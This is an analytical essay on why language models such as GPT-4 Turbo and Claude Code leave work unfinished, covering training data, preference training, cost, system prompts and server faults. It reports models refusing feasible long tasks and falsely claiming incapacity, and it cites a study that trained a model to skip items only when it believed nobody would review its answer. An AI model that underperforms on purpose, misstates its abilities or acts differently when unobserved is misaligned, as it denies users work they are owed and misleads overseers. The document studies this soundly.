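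In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) apply the same multiplication to prompts that contain several instructions. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, it should follow all the instructions in a ten-instruction prompt only 35% of the time. They cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time, and infer that the errors compound. But the 90% was only an illustration, and a model that follows each instruction 83% of the time would follow all ten about 15% of the time without any compounding.

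### Short example answers

After a model has learned from raw text, companies usually train it on example answers. If nearly all of the examples are short, the model may learn to stop early regardless of what the user asks for.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *LongWriter*. They took 180,000 example chat answers and made three training sets by removing every answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They trained GLM-4-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on each set separately and then asked for articles of up to 4,000 words. The longest answers came to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, close to the limits of the training sets, even though the model's first stage of training had included far longer documents.

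The second set contained 98% of the original examples and the third contained 99.9%. They differed by only about 3,400 examples, yet the model's longest answers doubled in length. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, a company could unintentionally shorten a chatbot's answers by training it on a new dataset with slightly fewer long examples.

Bai and colleagues also showed that the limit on output length could be raised. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 long answers, paragraph by paragraph from an outline, and added these to the training data. Models trained on the combined data could write answers of more than 10,000 words.

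In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel's May 2024 interview with the head of OpenAI's post-training team, Schulman said that most of the training data was "more like doing single steps at a time". He was explaining why models could not yet carry out whole coding projects, and he did not mention the laziness complaints. His remark makes it more likely that GPT-4 Turbo was trained on few examples of long, complete programs, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on fewer of them than the older GPT-4.

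A ceiling on length also doesn't explain the clearest cases of laziness. When Bai and colleagues asked eight leading models for articles of up to 30,000 words, the longest answers were around 2,000 words. Matt Wensing's list of weeks needed only 23 short lines, and many of the methods in Paul Gauthier's refactoring tasks were 10 to 25 lines long. Answers of that size are well under the ceiling, so if short examples caused these omissions, the model must have learned something from them other than a maximum length. It could have learned, for instance, to answer a request for many similar items with a sample.

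Schulman described another way a few examples can have a wide effect. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. OpenAI added a small number of examples, perhaps 30, in which the model explained that it could not do such things, and the model generalised this to many other abilities it lacked. Schulman presented this as a success, but the same kind of generalisation could also make a model deny abilities it has, as ChatGPT did when it told Wensing that it could not generate an exhaustive list. This is conjecture, since nobody has shown that it happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

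### Preferences for longer or shorter answers

Research from the month before GPT-4 Turbo came out found that post-training on people's judgments of sample answers made models' answers longer. This is the opposite of a popular explanation for the laziness, which is that the judges preferred brief answers and the model learned to be brief.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. They built a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trained Llama-7B to score highly on it. Its answers got longer in all three cases.

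They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Singhal and colleagues used OpenAI models instead of human judges to choose between answers from before and after the training. A model that had not improved would win 50% of the time.

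| Type of question | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Wins with the reward model | Wins with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from web research | 100 | 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from growing longer, for example by subtracting points for long ones. Some of these attempts made the training fail. In the others, the answers were usually shorter than after ordinary training but still longer than before it.

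This counts against the idea that preference training naturally makes models terse. It doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, because whether answers get longer or shorter depends on what the reward favours. With a lower target, the same formula would have shortened the answers. By late 2023, developers knew that chatbots tended to ramble, and OpenAI may have tried to correct this and overshot. Ma and Liu suggest something similar for later models but offer no evidence from training data.

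The answers in these experiments were also very short. Judges who prefer 230 tokens to 100 may not prefer 3,000 to 1,000, especially if they have to read both. And a longer answer can complete less of the task. Eric Hartford asked for a streaming client and got a list of steps, and a reward for length would not have penalized a long list.

Schulman thought OpenAI's labelling might favour verbosity, because the company tended to train on one message at a time, and a short reply that offers to continue looks less complete than one that covers everything. By this reasoning, a judge who read the code carefully would mark down a placeholder. But Schulman also said people waiting for text to appear prefer the model to get to the point. He did not say this had affected GPT-4 Turbo, but if OpenAI trained it partly on the reactions of ChatGPT's users, their impatience could have pushed it toward shorter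 answers.

Schulman did confirm that OpenAI had changed a great deal in post-training. Patel observed that the latest GPT-4 had an Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, about 100 points higher than the original's, and Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training. A company that keeps adjusting a model to win such comparisons has many chances to change a habit that the comparisons rarely test.

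### Later models and very long requests

Models released after GPT-4 Turbo also fell short on long requests. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2025) tested 26 models from several companies, including GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, included answering open questions, summarising long documents, reasoning through problems and writing stories. The researchers requested each task at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and phrased each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which produced 10,800 requests.

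For the exact lengths, the score depends on the gap *d* between the answer's length and the requested length, as a fraction of the requested length:

- if the answer is too short, score = 100 × e^(5*d*), where *d* is negative
- if it is long enough, score = 100 × e^(−2*d*)

If a user asks for 1,000 words, an answer of 500 words has a *d* of −0.5 and scores 100 × e^(−2.5), or about 8. An answer of 1,500 words has a *d* of 0.5 and scores 100 × e^(−1), or about 37. Zhang and colleagues penalised short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text but has to write whatever is missing.

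Twenty-three of the 26 models averaged below 60. o3-mini did best, with 75.4, and GPT-4o scored 49.1. The scoring penalizes even small shortfalls heavily. An answer that is only 10% too short scores 61, so a model that always fell short by that much would have come third. The serious failures were on the longest requests, where no model consistently scored above 40 once the target reached 4,096 words.

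Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could write as much as their makers advertised. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the model's output limit if that was lower, and looked only at each model's longest answers. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target in the longest tenth of their answers. Only two Qwen models met it in the longest quarter. Output limits held back Gemini 2.0 Flash and some of the Qwen models, but the other models that failed stopped far below their limits.

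Zhang and colleagues described two "lazy strategies" in some of the short answers. In a direct refusal, the model declines the task and writes almost nothing. In a refusal with an attempt, it says that the full length is impossible and provides an outline, an opening or a shorter version. In one example, o1-mini replied that 8,192 words "exceeds the capacity of a single response", although its output limit was 65,536 tokens, several times what the task needed.

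These refusals were negligible for requests of up to 1,024 words and rare at 2,048. At 4,096 words, they made up less than 5% of answers for most models. At 8,192, they averaged above 10% across all models and were close to 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini. o3-mini mostly refused outright, while o1-mini mostly wrote a shorter piece. Meta's Llama models refused least.

To find refusals, the researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "platform limitations", and counted any answer under 100 words as a direct refusal. This method could count a character's apology in a story as a refusal, although the very low rates at 1,024 words suggest this seldom happened. It would also miss answers that stopped early without comment, so the true rate of underreach was probably higher.

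Lack of ability can't easily explain o3-mini's refusals, because the model had the best overall score for following length instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the refusals are a by-product of safety training, which teaches models to decline some requests. That is possible, but they did not test it, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats refusing a task because of its length as a mistake.

A low score does not always mean that a model did less than it could. When the researchers asked the models how many words they had written, the models tended to overestimate on long tasks, and GLM-4-9B gave the number in the request regardless of how much it had written. A model that writes 6,000 words instead of 8,192 may therefore have misjudged the length. This problem doesn't arise with a file of 40 functions, because the model only has to work through them in order.

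Planning removed much of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues asked four models for 8,192 words of creative text and gave them an outline, which each model refined before writing. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 1.7 to 71.9 and its average error fell from 85% to 16%, which shows that it had been capable of writing most of the missing text.

### Unfinished code in the training text

Placeholders probably come from the tutorials and forum answers in the raw text, where writers often leave code out. That would fit Gauthier's success with diffs, but it is unknown how common placeholders were in GPT-4 Turbo's training data.

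Zhang and colleagues looked for the origin of short answers in four base models, which are trained on raw text without post-training. They gave the models prompts with examples showing how to respond, and asked for 8,192 words. Average answers ranged from 567 to 1,090 words, and between 5% and 21% of answers contained some form of refusal. The researchers concluded that the problem starts in the first stage of training and that post-training may make it worse.

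The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A base model imitates the examples in its prompt, so short examples would have produced short answers. The base models' training data may also have included ChatGPT output, in which case they could have copied the refusals from a model that learned them in post-training. The post-trained versions of these models did better on the 8,192-word tasks, so post-training seems to have reduced the problem overall for these four models.

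Tutorials are also a poor explanation for the timing of the complaints, because the older GPT-4 was trained on them too. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and may have included more unfinished code written by chatbots, but there is no evidence that this contributed to the complaints.

### Models that could have written more

A stronger reason to blame training is that models that can finish a task differ greatly in whether they do. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) asked models for a library of 100 Python functions and ran the code to count the correct ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

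Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced an average of 99.8 correct functions over five attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much better at programming, produced three every time. Missing and broken functions both lower the count, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost certainly stopped after a few functions rather than writing 97 broken ones on each attempt.

GPT-4o mini averaged 84.6 correct functions over five attempts at writing 100, with a standard deviation of 30.8. Those figures are only possible if four attempts produced complete libraries and one produced 23 correct functions. A user who made the request once would probably have been satisfied, but one user in five would have had good reason to call the model lazy.

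The models did much worse on stories. Asked for 100 chapters, GPT-4o mini wrote about seven and Qwen2.5-7B about ten. He et al. found that the models commonly stopped early, sometimes with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful", or jumped from an early chapter straight to the last. They attribute the early stopping to the instructions falling out of the context window. That can't explain the examples they examined in detail, which went wrong after about 750 and 1,500 tokens, because models of this family can take in tens of thousands. They also mention the length of training examples as a possible cause but don't test it.

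They then made Qwen2.5-7B keep writing without further training. Their software blocked the stop token and closing remarks until the model reached the last chapter, and made the next chapter's title more likely once a chapter was long enough. The average story grew from 445 words to 15,651, and an automated judge did not rate the quality lower. Since the model's weights had not changed, it must already have been able to write far more than it usually did.

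Ma and Liu looked for the same gap between ability and behaviour in December 2025, using GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked each model to answer a question about several topics in quantum physics, list at least eight problems in aligning AI with human values, and write a 1,000-word essay. They gave each prompt once with default instructions and once with an extra instruction to be as detailed as possible. GPT-4o's essay was 326 words with the default instructions and 988 with the extra one. DeepSeek's went from 130 words to 712.

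Three prompts are too few to support the claim that laziness is "pervasive". Ma and Liu also raised the temperature from 0 to about 0.7 when they added the instruction, so the experiment can't show which change lengthened the answers. It still shows underreach, because GPT-4o could write an essay of nearly the right length but by default wrote a third as much.

One of their results contradicts their summary. They write that default answers were significantly shorter across all models and prompts, but GPT-4o's list of alignment problems was 299 words long by default and 269 when they asked for more detail. They interpret this as a bias towards brevity so strong that it overrode the instruction. But if both longer and shorter second answers count as evidence of laziness, no result could have counted against the theory. The number of items is better evidence because it can be checked without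 a second answer. GPT-4o gave five problems when the prompt asked for at least eight.

Researchers have also made a model lazy on purpose. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) reported that when they adjusted only 5% of a small model's trainable weights, it was harder to teach it to skip items on a list than to teach it traits such as flattery. They suspect that the list format was responsible. With fuller training, they had already produced a version of the model that skipped items only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer.

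## Cost and changes to the service as an explanation

Many of the people complaining in November 2023 suspected that OpenAI had cut answers short to save money. Digital Trends listed this theory alongside two others: that OpenAI had merged several models, and that running GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo at the same time had overloaded its servers.

The suspicion about money can mean three things. OpenAI may have deliberately made answers shorter. It may have built a cheaper model that left work out as an unplanned side effect. Or ChatGPT or the servers may have had an accidental fault, perhaps caused by an attempt to save computing power. When OpenAI wrote in December that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", it denied deliberate shortening but did not rule out a cheaper model or a fault.

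### Price and capacity in November 2023

OpenAI was short of computing power. On 14 November, eight days after announcing GPT-4 Turbo, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Altman said the surge in usage had "exceeded our capacity", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). The Independent counted six days of outages on OpenAI's status tracker since the announcement.

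Existing subscribers could also send only 40 messages every three hours, down from 50 in the summer. Custom GPTs, introduced in November, at first had a cap of only 25, according to the forum post in *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*. OpenAI later replaced the fixed cap with one that varied with demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces flexible message limit for GPT-4, which not everyone likes* reports that some users then reached the cap after 10 to 17 requests.

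These facts support the claim that OpenAI had a motive, but they also show that it was willing to ration openly. On launch day, OpenAI doubled the number of tokens per minute that its paying GPT-4 customers could use through the API, which fits badly with a plan to ration by shortening answers.

In the same announcement, OpenAI priced GPT-4 Turbo at one cent per thousand input tokens and three cents per thousand output tokens, compared with three and six cents for the standard GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that it had "optimized its performance" to offer the lower price, but did not explain how. It may have made the model smaller, run it more efficiently or accepted a lower profit margin.

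Digital Trends also repeated an April 2023 estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or 36 cents a query. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of running GPT-4 Turbo, whose longest possible answer, 4,096 tokens, sold for about 12 cents through the API. If a typical query had cost 36 cents, OpenAI would have lost money on almost every answer it sold.

### What a short answer saves

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber paid $20 a month however long the answers were. At GPT-4 Turbo's API price, $20 buys about 160 answers of the maximum length, or five a day. Heavy users could easily exceed that, so OpenAI had a reason to want shorter answers from ChatGPT.

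But a lazy answer saves money only if the user doesn't ask for the rest. Suppose a programmer pastes in a 4,000-token file and asks for the whole file back with changes. At API prices, reading the file costs four cents and writing it out costs 12, for a total of 16 cents. If the model writes only a quarter of the file, the total is seven cents. If the programmer then complains and gets the complete file, the model has to read the original file and its partial answer before writing everything out, which adds 17 cents and brings the total to 24.

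On these figures, OpenAI would save money only if at least 47% of such users settled for the partial answer. The share falls to 25% if the servers can reuse all their earlier computation on the conversation. OpenAI's real costs are unknown, so these percentages are only rough, but they show why cutting code short is an unreliable way to save money. Trimming pleasantries and repeated explanations would save tokens without prompting a second request.

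On the API, by contrast, OpenAI charges by the token, so it earns less from shorter answers. A customer who gets a quarter of the file pays three cents for output rather than 12. Paul Gauthier's tests with aider had shown that GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders on the API too. Shortening those answers would have helped OpenAI only if it was selling tokens at a loss, or if it had so little capacity that it preferred to serve more customers rather than earn more from each.

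The API evidence shows that a measure applied only to ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI, with ChatGPT's subscribers in mind, trained a single model to be brief and accepted lower revenue from the API. But the only evidence for deliberate shortening is that OpenAI had a motive, and the company also asked users for examples of laziness and released a model meant to reduce it, which would be strange if it had wanted short answers.

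### Could a cheaper model do less by accident?

A switch to a model that was cheaper to run fits the facts better. The model would behave the same way in ChatGPT and the API, the complaints would start when OpenAI introduced it, and OpenAI could have caused them unintentionally.

The Decoder's *OpenAI doubles GPT-4 messages for ChatGPT Plus users* had raised a similar suspicion in July 2023 about the June snapshot of GPT-4. That version wrote noticeably faster than the March one, and the outlet suggested that it might be more efficient but somewhat lower in quality. But it also noted that GPT-3.5 had been similarly faster than GPT-3 with no loss of quality.

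The cost explanation is weakest in assuming that making a model cheaper to run also makes it lazier. A company can reduce a model's running costs by giving it fewer weights or by storing each weight with less precision. Either could make the model less capable, but GPT-4 Turbo did better than its predecessors on aider's short exercises. Small models also don't necessarily stop early. The small Qwen model wrote far more of the 100 Python functions requested than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. If cost-cutting made GPT-4 Turbo lazy, it probably did so through changes in training.

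### ChatGPT's system prompt

Changing the system prompt would have been easier than making a new model, and users had some evidence about what the prompt contained. PromptHub's *OpenAI* has a copy dated 10 November 2023, before most of the complaints. Much of it concerns image generation, including an instruction to produce only one image even if the user requests more. The instructions for the web-browsing tool forbid summaries of more than 80 words, probably to avoid copying other people's text, since the rule appears next to others against reproducing lyrics and recipes. The same passage includes instructions to "be very thorough" and to keep trying. The copy contains no instruction to shorten code.

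omarbadran's *ChatGPT w/ GPT4 system prompt* collects prompts from several versions of ChatGPT, which suggest that the default prompt had changed by 11 December. The 80-word rule was gone from the default version but remained in a custom GPT called Game Time. ChatGPT Classic had no tools and a prompt of only a few lines. Anyone could therefore have run a useful experiment by giving the same long coding request to ChatGPT Classic and the default version, perhaps 50 times each, and counting the placeholders in the replies.

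In early 2024, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel posted what he presented as ChatGPT's system prompt and argued that it had made ChatGPT worse than six months before, according to the Korean forum post *ChatGPT의 게으름은 무려 1,700 토큰짜리 시스템 프롬프트 때문이라는 주장이 제기됨*. The text was about 1,700 tokens long and included the 80-word rule.

Card, in *chatgpt prompt speculations*, tried Patel's prompt-extraction method several times and got a text without that rule. The video Patel posted as proof also showed ChatGPT producing the version without it. Card considered random variation, a change of prompt and outright invention as explanations, and thought invention was perhaps the most likely. But the rule appears in PromptHub's and omarbadran's copies, both dated before Patel's post, so Patel more likely had a real prompt from an earlier date or another version of ChatGPT.

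Even if Patel's text was genuine, it is a weak explanation for missing code. Its length wasn't a problem, because 1,700 tokens take up just over 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's context window. The default prompt apparently no longer contained the 80-word rule by 11 December, but people kept complaining. The rule might have made some answers shorter if the model applied it more widely than OpenAI intended, but it can't explain the placeholders that aider got through the API.

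The API may sometimes add hidden prompts, though. *133 posts tagged “gpt”* (Willison, 2025) describes a test from August 2025 in which Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API without supplying one, and it answered correctly. Another user extracted what looked like a hidden prompt that set the model's wordiness to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. There is no sign that GPT-4 Turbo had such a prompt in 2023, but if it did, aider's tests would not have excluded it.

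OpenAI has also attributed a change in behaviour to a system prompt. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update to GPT-4o. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched the update with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone. McLaughlin called the replacement a first fix, so the prompt may not have been the only cause.

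### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case of this kind involves Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. In early 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Intended benefit | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
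| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before and while it answers. In February, Anthropic had set it to high for Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, the company changed the default to medium, after its tests showed a small loss of quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the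 setting more visible. The company later called the change the wrong trade-off and reversed it.

The bug came from an attempt to reduce processing when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to its earlier reasons for an edit. Anthropic also temporarily caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, the cache has expired and the servers must reprocess the whole conversation. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point so there would be less text to process.

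Instead, the program deleted it at every later step of the session, so the model had less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. The change was meant to save computing, but it probably wasted it, because the repeated deletions also prevented the servers from using the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The third change resembles what people suspected of ChatGPT in 2023. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

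The line didn't ask for shorter programs, and it made an exception for demanding tasks, yet coding quality fell. This makes it more plausible that an instruction about summaries or tone could have affected code in 2023. It is weaker evidence that such an instruction could explain the size of the decline, because a 3% drop is much smaller than what users described.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

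Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual mix of feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so users could accurately report quite different symptoms, and the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

Some of the faults were also too small for ordinary tests to detect. If a model's success rate falls from 60% to 57%, a tester needs about 4,200 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but an 89-task benchmark like aider's would still usually miss the drop.

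The deletion bug escaped detection for other reasons. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and many tests start a new session. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests missed it, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Stale sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were normal for some customers. Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open at the time, and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones.

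Users had better records than in 2023. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the model had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it immediately. Its reasoning had also become shallower, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's audit, but lower effort and lost reasoning would both produce changes like these.

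According to the published dates, none of the three problems was active from 11 to 15 April, at least for people who had installed the latest version. Any of them who noticed a decline on those days was seeing ordinary variation or a problem that Anthropic had not identified.

### Was it about money after all?

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Some readers doubted its account, including one commenter quoted by InfoQ who suspected that the company had wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that shorter waits were an excuse. Anthropic did cite cost, but as a cost to users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that returning to a very long session could use up a large part of a subscriber's allowance. With a flat subscription, though, reducing that usage also saves the company money. Anthropic separately told Fortune that computing power was a constraint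 across the industry.

The lower reasoning effort is harder to classify than either side suggests. Anthropic made the change deliberately, knowing it would slightly reduce quality. It didn't alter the model, and it told users, so its denial is literally true. But after 4 March, the same request could produce less thorough work because Anthropic had decided to make the model think less. OpenAI could have made a similar trade-off in 2023, expecting a small loss on most tasks and overlooking a large one on long code. Its statement that the laziness was unintentional would still have been honest.

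Other claims about Claude Code remain unproven. A Reddit user reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had supposedly removed them, and wrote a script to counter five bad habits. InfoQ treated the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this was one user's experience, and the script changed five things at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Other users complained that Claude Code passed tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected, which Anthropic's account doesn't mention.

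### Server faults and a search without a culprit

The Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's API, but some earlier faults were in the software that ran the models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a bug had lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and that a second bug had affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. In the notice, which Willison reproduced, the company denied reducing quality in response to demand. A similar fault at OpenAI could explain short answers in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API.

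OpenAI had a shorter episode that August, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a switch that automatically chose a model for each request. The switch broke for part of a day, and Altman wrote that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Users who thought they were getting a worse model during those hours were probably right, although no model had changed.

Complaints can also grow without one clear cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, users increasingly reported that Codex, its programming tool, was performing badly. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI spent a week investigating. The team removed more than 60 optional settings from the system, sorted through over 100 reports a day, and traced individual conversations to the machines that had run them.

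The team found no single large problem. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens had made answers switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested two months of changes to the prompt and concluded they had not contributed.

Part of the trouble came from how people were using Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. More sessions were reaching that point, and tests showed that performance fell with each summary. Users had also connected more outside tools, which can make tasks harder for the model. The investigation found that one update had cut token use by about 10% without reducing performance on several tests, so using fewer tokens doesn't always mean doing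 less work.

### Do busy servers make models worse?

Ethan Mollick suggested in 2023 that busy servers make models do less. If so, the models' performance should follow the daily and weekly pattern of people's work. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, looked for such a pattern.

They sent the same physics question to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, asked which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were correct. Each correct decision to select or reject a statement earned a quarter of a point. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 out of 1, and the scores showed no upward or downward trend.

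Tschisgale and Wulff then averaged each group of ten answers and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves. Six waves passed their test of statistical significance. Two repeated about once a week, and the other four repeated every nine to 31 hours or so. None repeated exactly every 24 hours, which they attributed to a daily rhythm that differed between weekdays and weekends. Together, the waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. When they lined up most strongly, their combined high and low were 14 percentage points apart.

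*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, the full paper under its revised title, suggests how load could cause this. A provider with busy servers may shorten prompts, limit the model to a smaller vocabulary or send requests to a compressed version of it. Tschisgale and Wulff did not establish that OpenAI did any of these things. They proposed repeating the test on a model running on its own machine, where other people's requests could not affect it.

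The paper's numbers also give reason to doubt the rhythm. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers should have one of about 0.082 by chance alone. The published strengths of the six waves, together with their 20.3% share, imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083. Chance therefore explains nearly all of the variation, leaving room for only a small rhythm.

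Six significant waves are also weaker evidence than they seem. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, so about four should have passed by chance. The true share could be well below 20%, and the study can't rule out zero.

A much smaller test found no such pattern. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes running GPT-4.1 on the same machine-learning task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, but the average quality of its results was fairly stable. Five days are too few to detect a small effect.

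Neither study measured how much work the model left out. Tschisgale and Wulff asked GPT-4o for a full written solution but scored only its choice of statements. Even a strong daily rhythm would not explain the complaints of 2023 well, because answers would improve every night or weekend. Overload lasting for weeks would fit better, but it should have eased as OpenAI added capacity, without requiring a new model.

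### GPT-6 Astra and other complaints of 2026

OpenAI's users complained again in 2026, and in one case the company confirmed that in January it had accidentally cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time. That error affected how long the model worked on a problem, so it is closer to laziness than a bug that garbles text would be.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is much weaker. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, says that within days of the model's release in September 2026, praise had given way to complaints that it had become less intelligent. Chinese-speaking users claimed to be the worst affected and believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere had trouble connecting. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing power but offered no measurements.

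The article's headline credits OpenAI with starting to fix the problem because some users felt that a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, released on 15 September, had helped a little. The article includes no statement from OpenAI that it had found a fault or redirected anyone's requests. An app update can contain many changes, and people who install it hoping for an improvement may perceive one.

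快科技 also recommended a web page that claims to detect a substituted model. The user gives GPT-6 Astra three random challenges and pastes the answers into the page. When asked for random numbers, each language model tends to produce its own characteristic mix, which the page uses to identify the model. This could provide better evidence than a feeling that answers have got worse, but the article gives no error rate for the page, and a change in the system prompt or settings might also alter the numbers. Identifying the model also would not show whether it had left work undone.

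### What carries over to 2023

The later cases make an accidental fault in 2023 more plausible. Companies with far more experience of running chatbots than OpenAI had then shipped changes that made their products worse, and their tests missed the problems for days or weeks. In November 2023, OpenAI released a new model and custom GPTs and saw a surge of users, all within days. Two employees had publicly mentioned a bug, and the Claude Code faults show that a bug can make responses worse without any change to the model.

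But Anthropic could trace the problem to Claude Code partly because its API was unaffected. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo left out code through the API as well as in ChatGPT. A single fault that explains both would have to be in the model or in servers that ChatGPT and the API shared. A server fault would also have to have lasted a long time, because Gauthier was getting placeholders in December and staff at Cursor still found the January snapshot lazy at times.

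Published investigations are also a biased sample. A company that finds an embarrassing bug can explain it, apologise and promise better tests, but it would be unlikely to publish an account of secretly shortening answers to save money. The known cases therefore show that accidents happen and can look like deliberate cuts, but not how often deliberate cuts happen.

OpenAI could settle much of this with records it may still have. It could compare how often the older GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo finished the work on long requests sent in the autumn of 2023, separately for ChatGPT and the API. If the completion rate changed suddenly on a date when only the system prompt or the servers changed, that would suggest the service was the cause. If GPT-4 Turbo left out more from its first day in both ChatGPT and the API, the model would be the likelier cause, though that would not show whether OpenAI had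 made it that way to save money.
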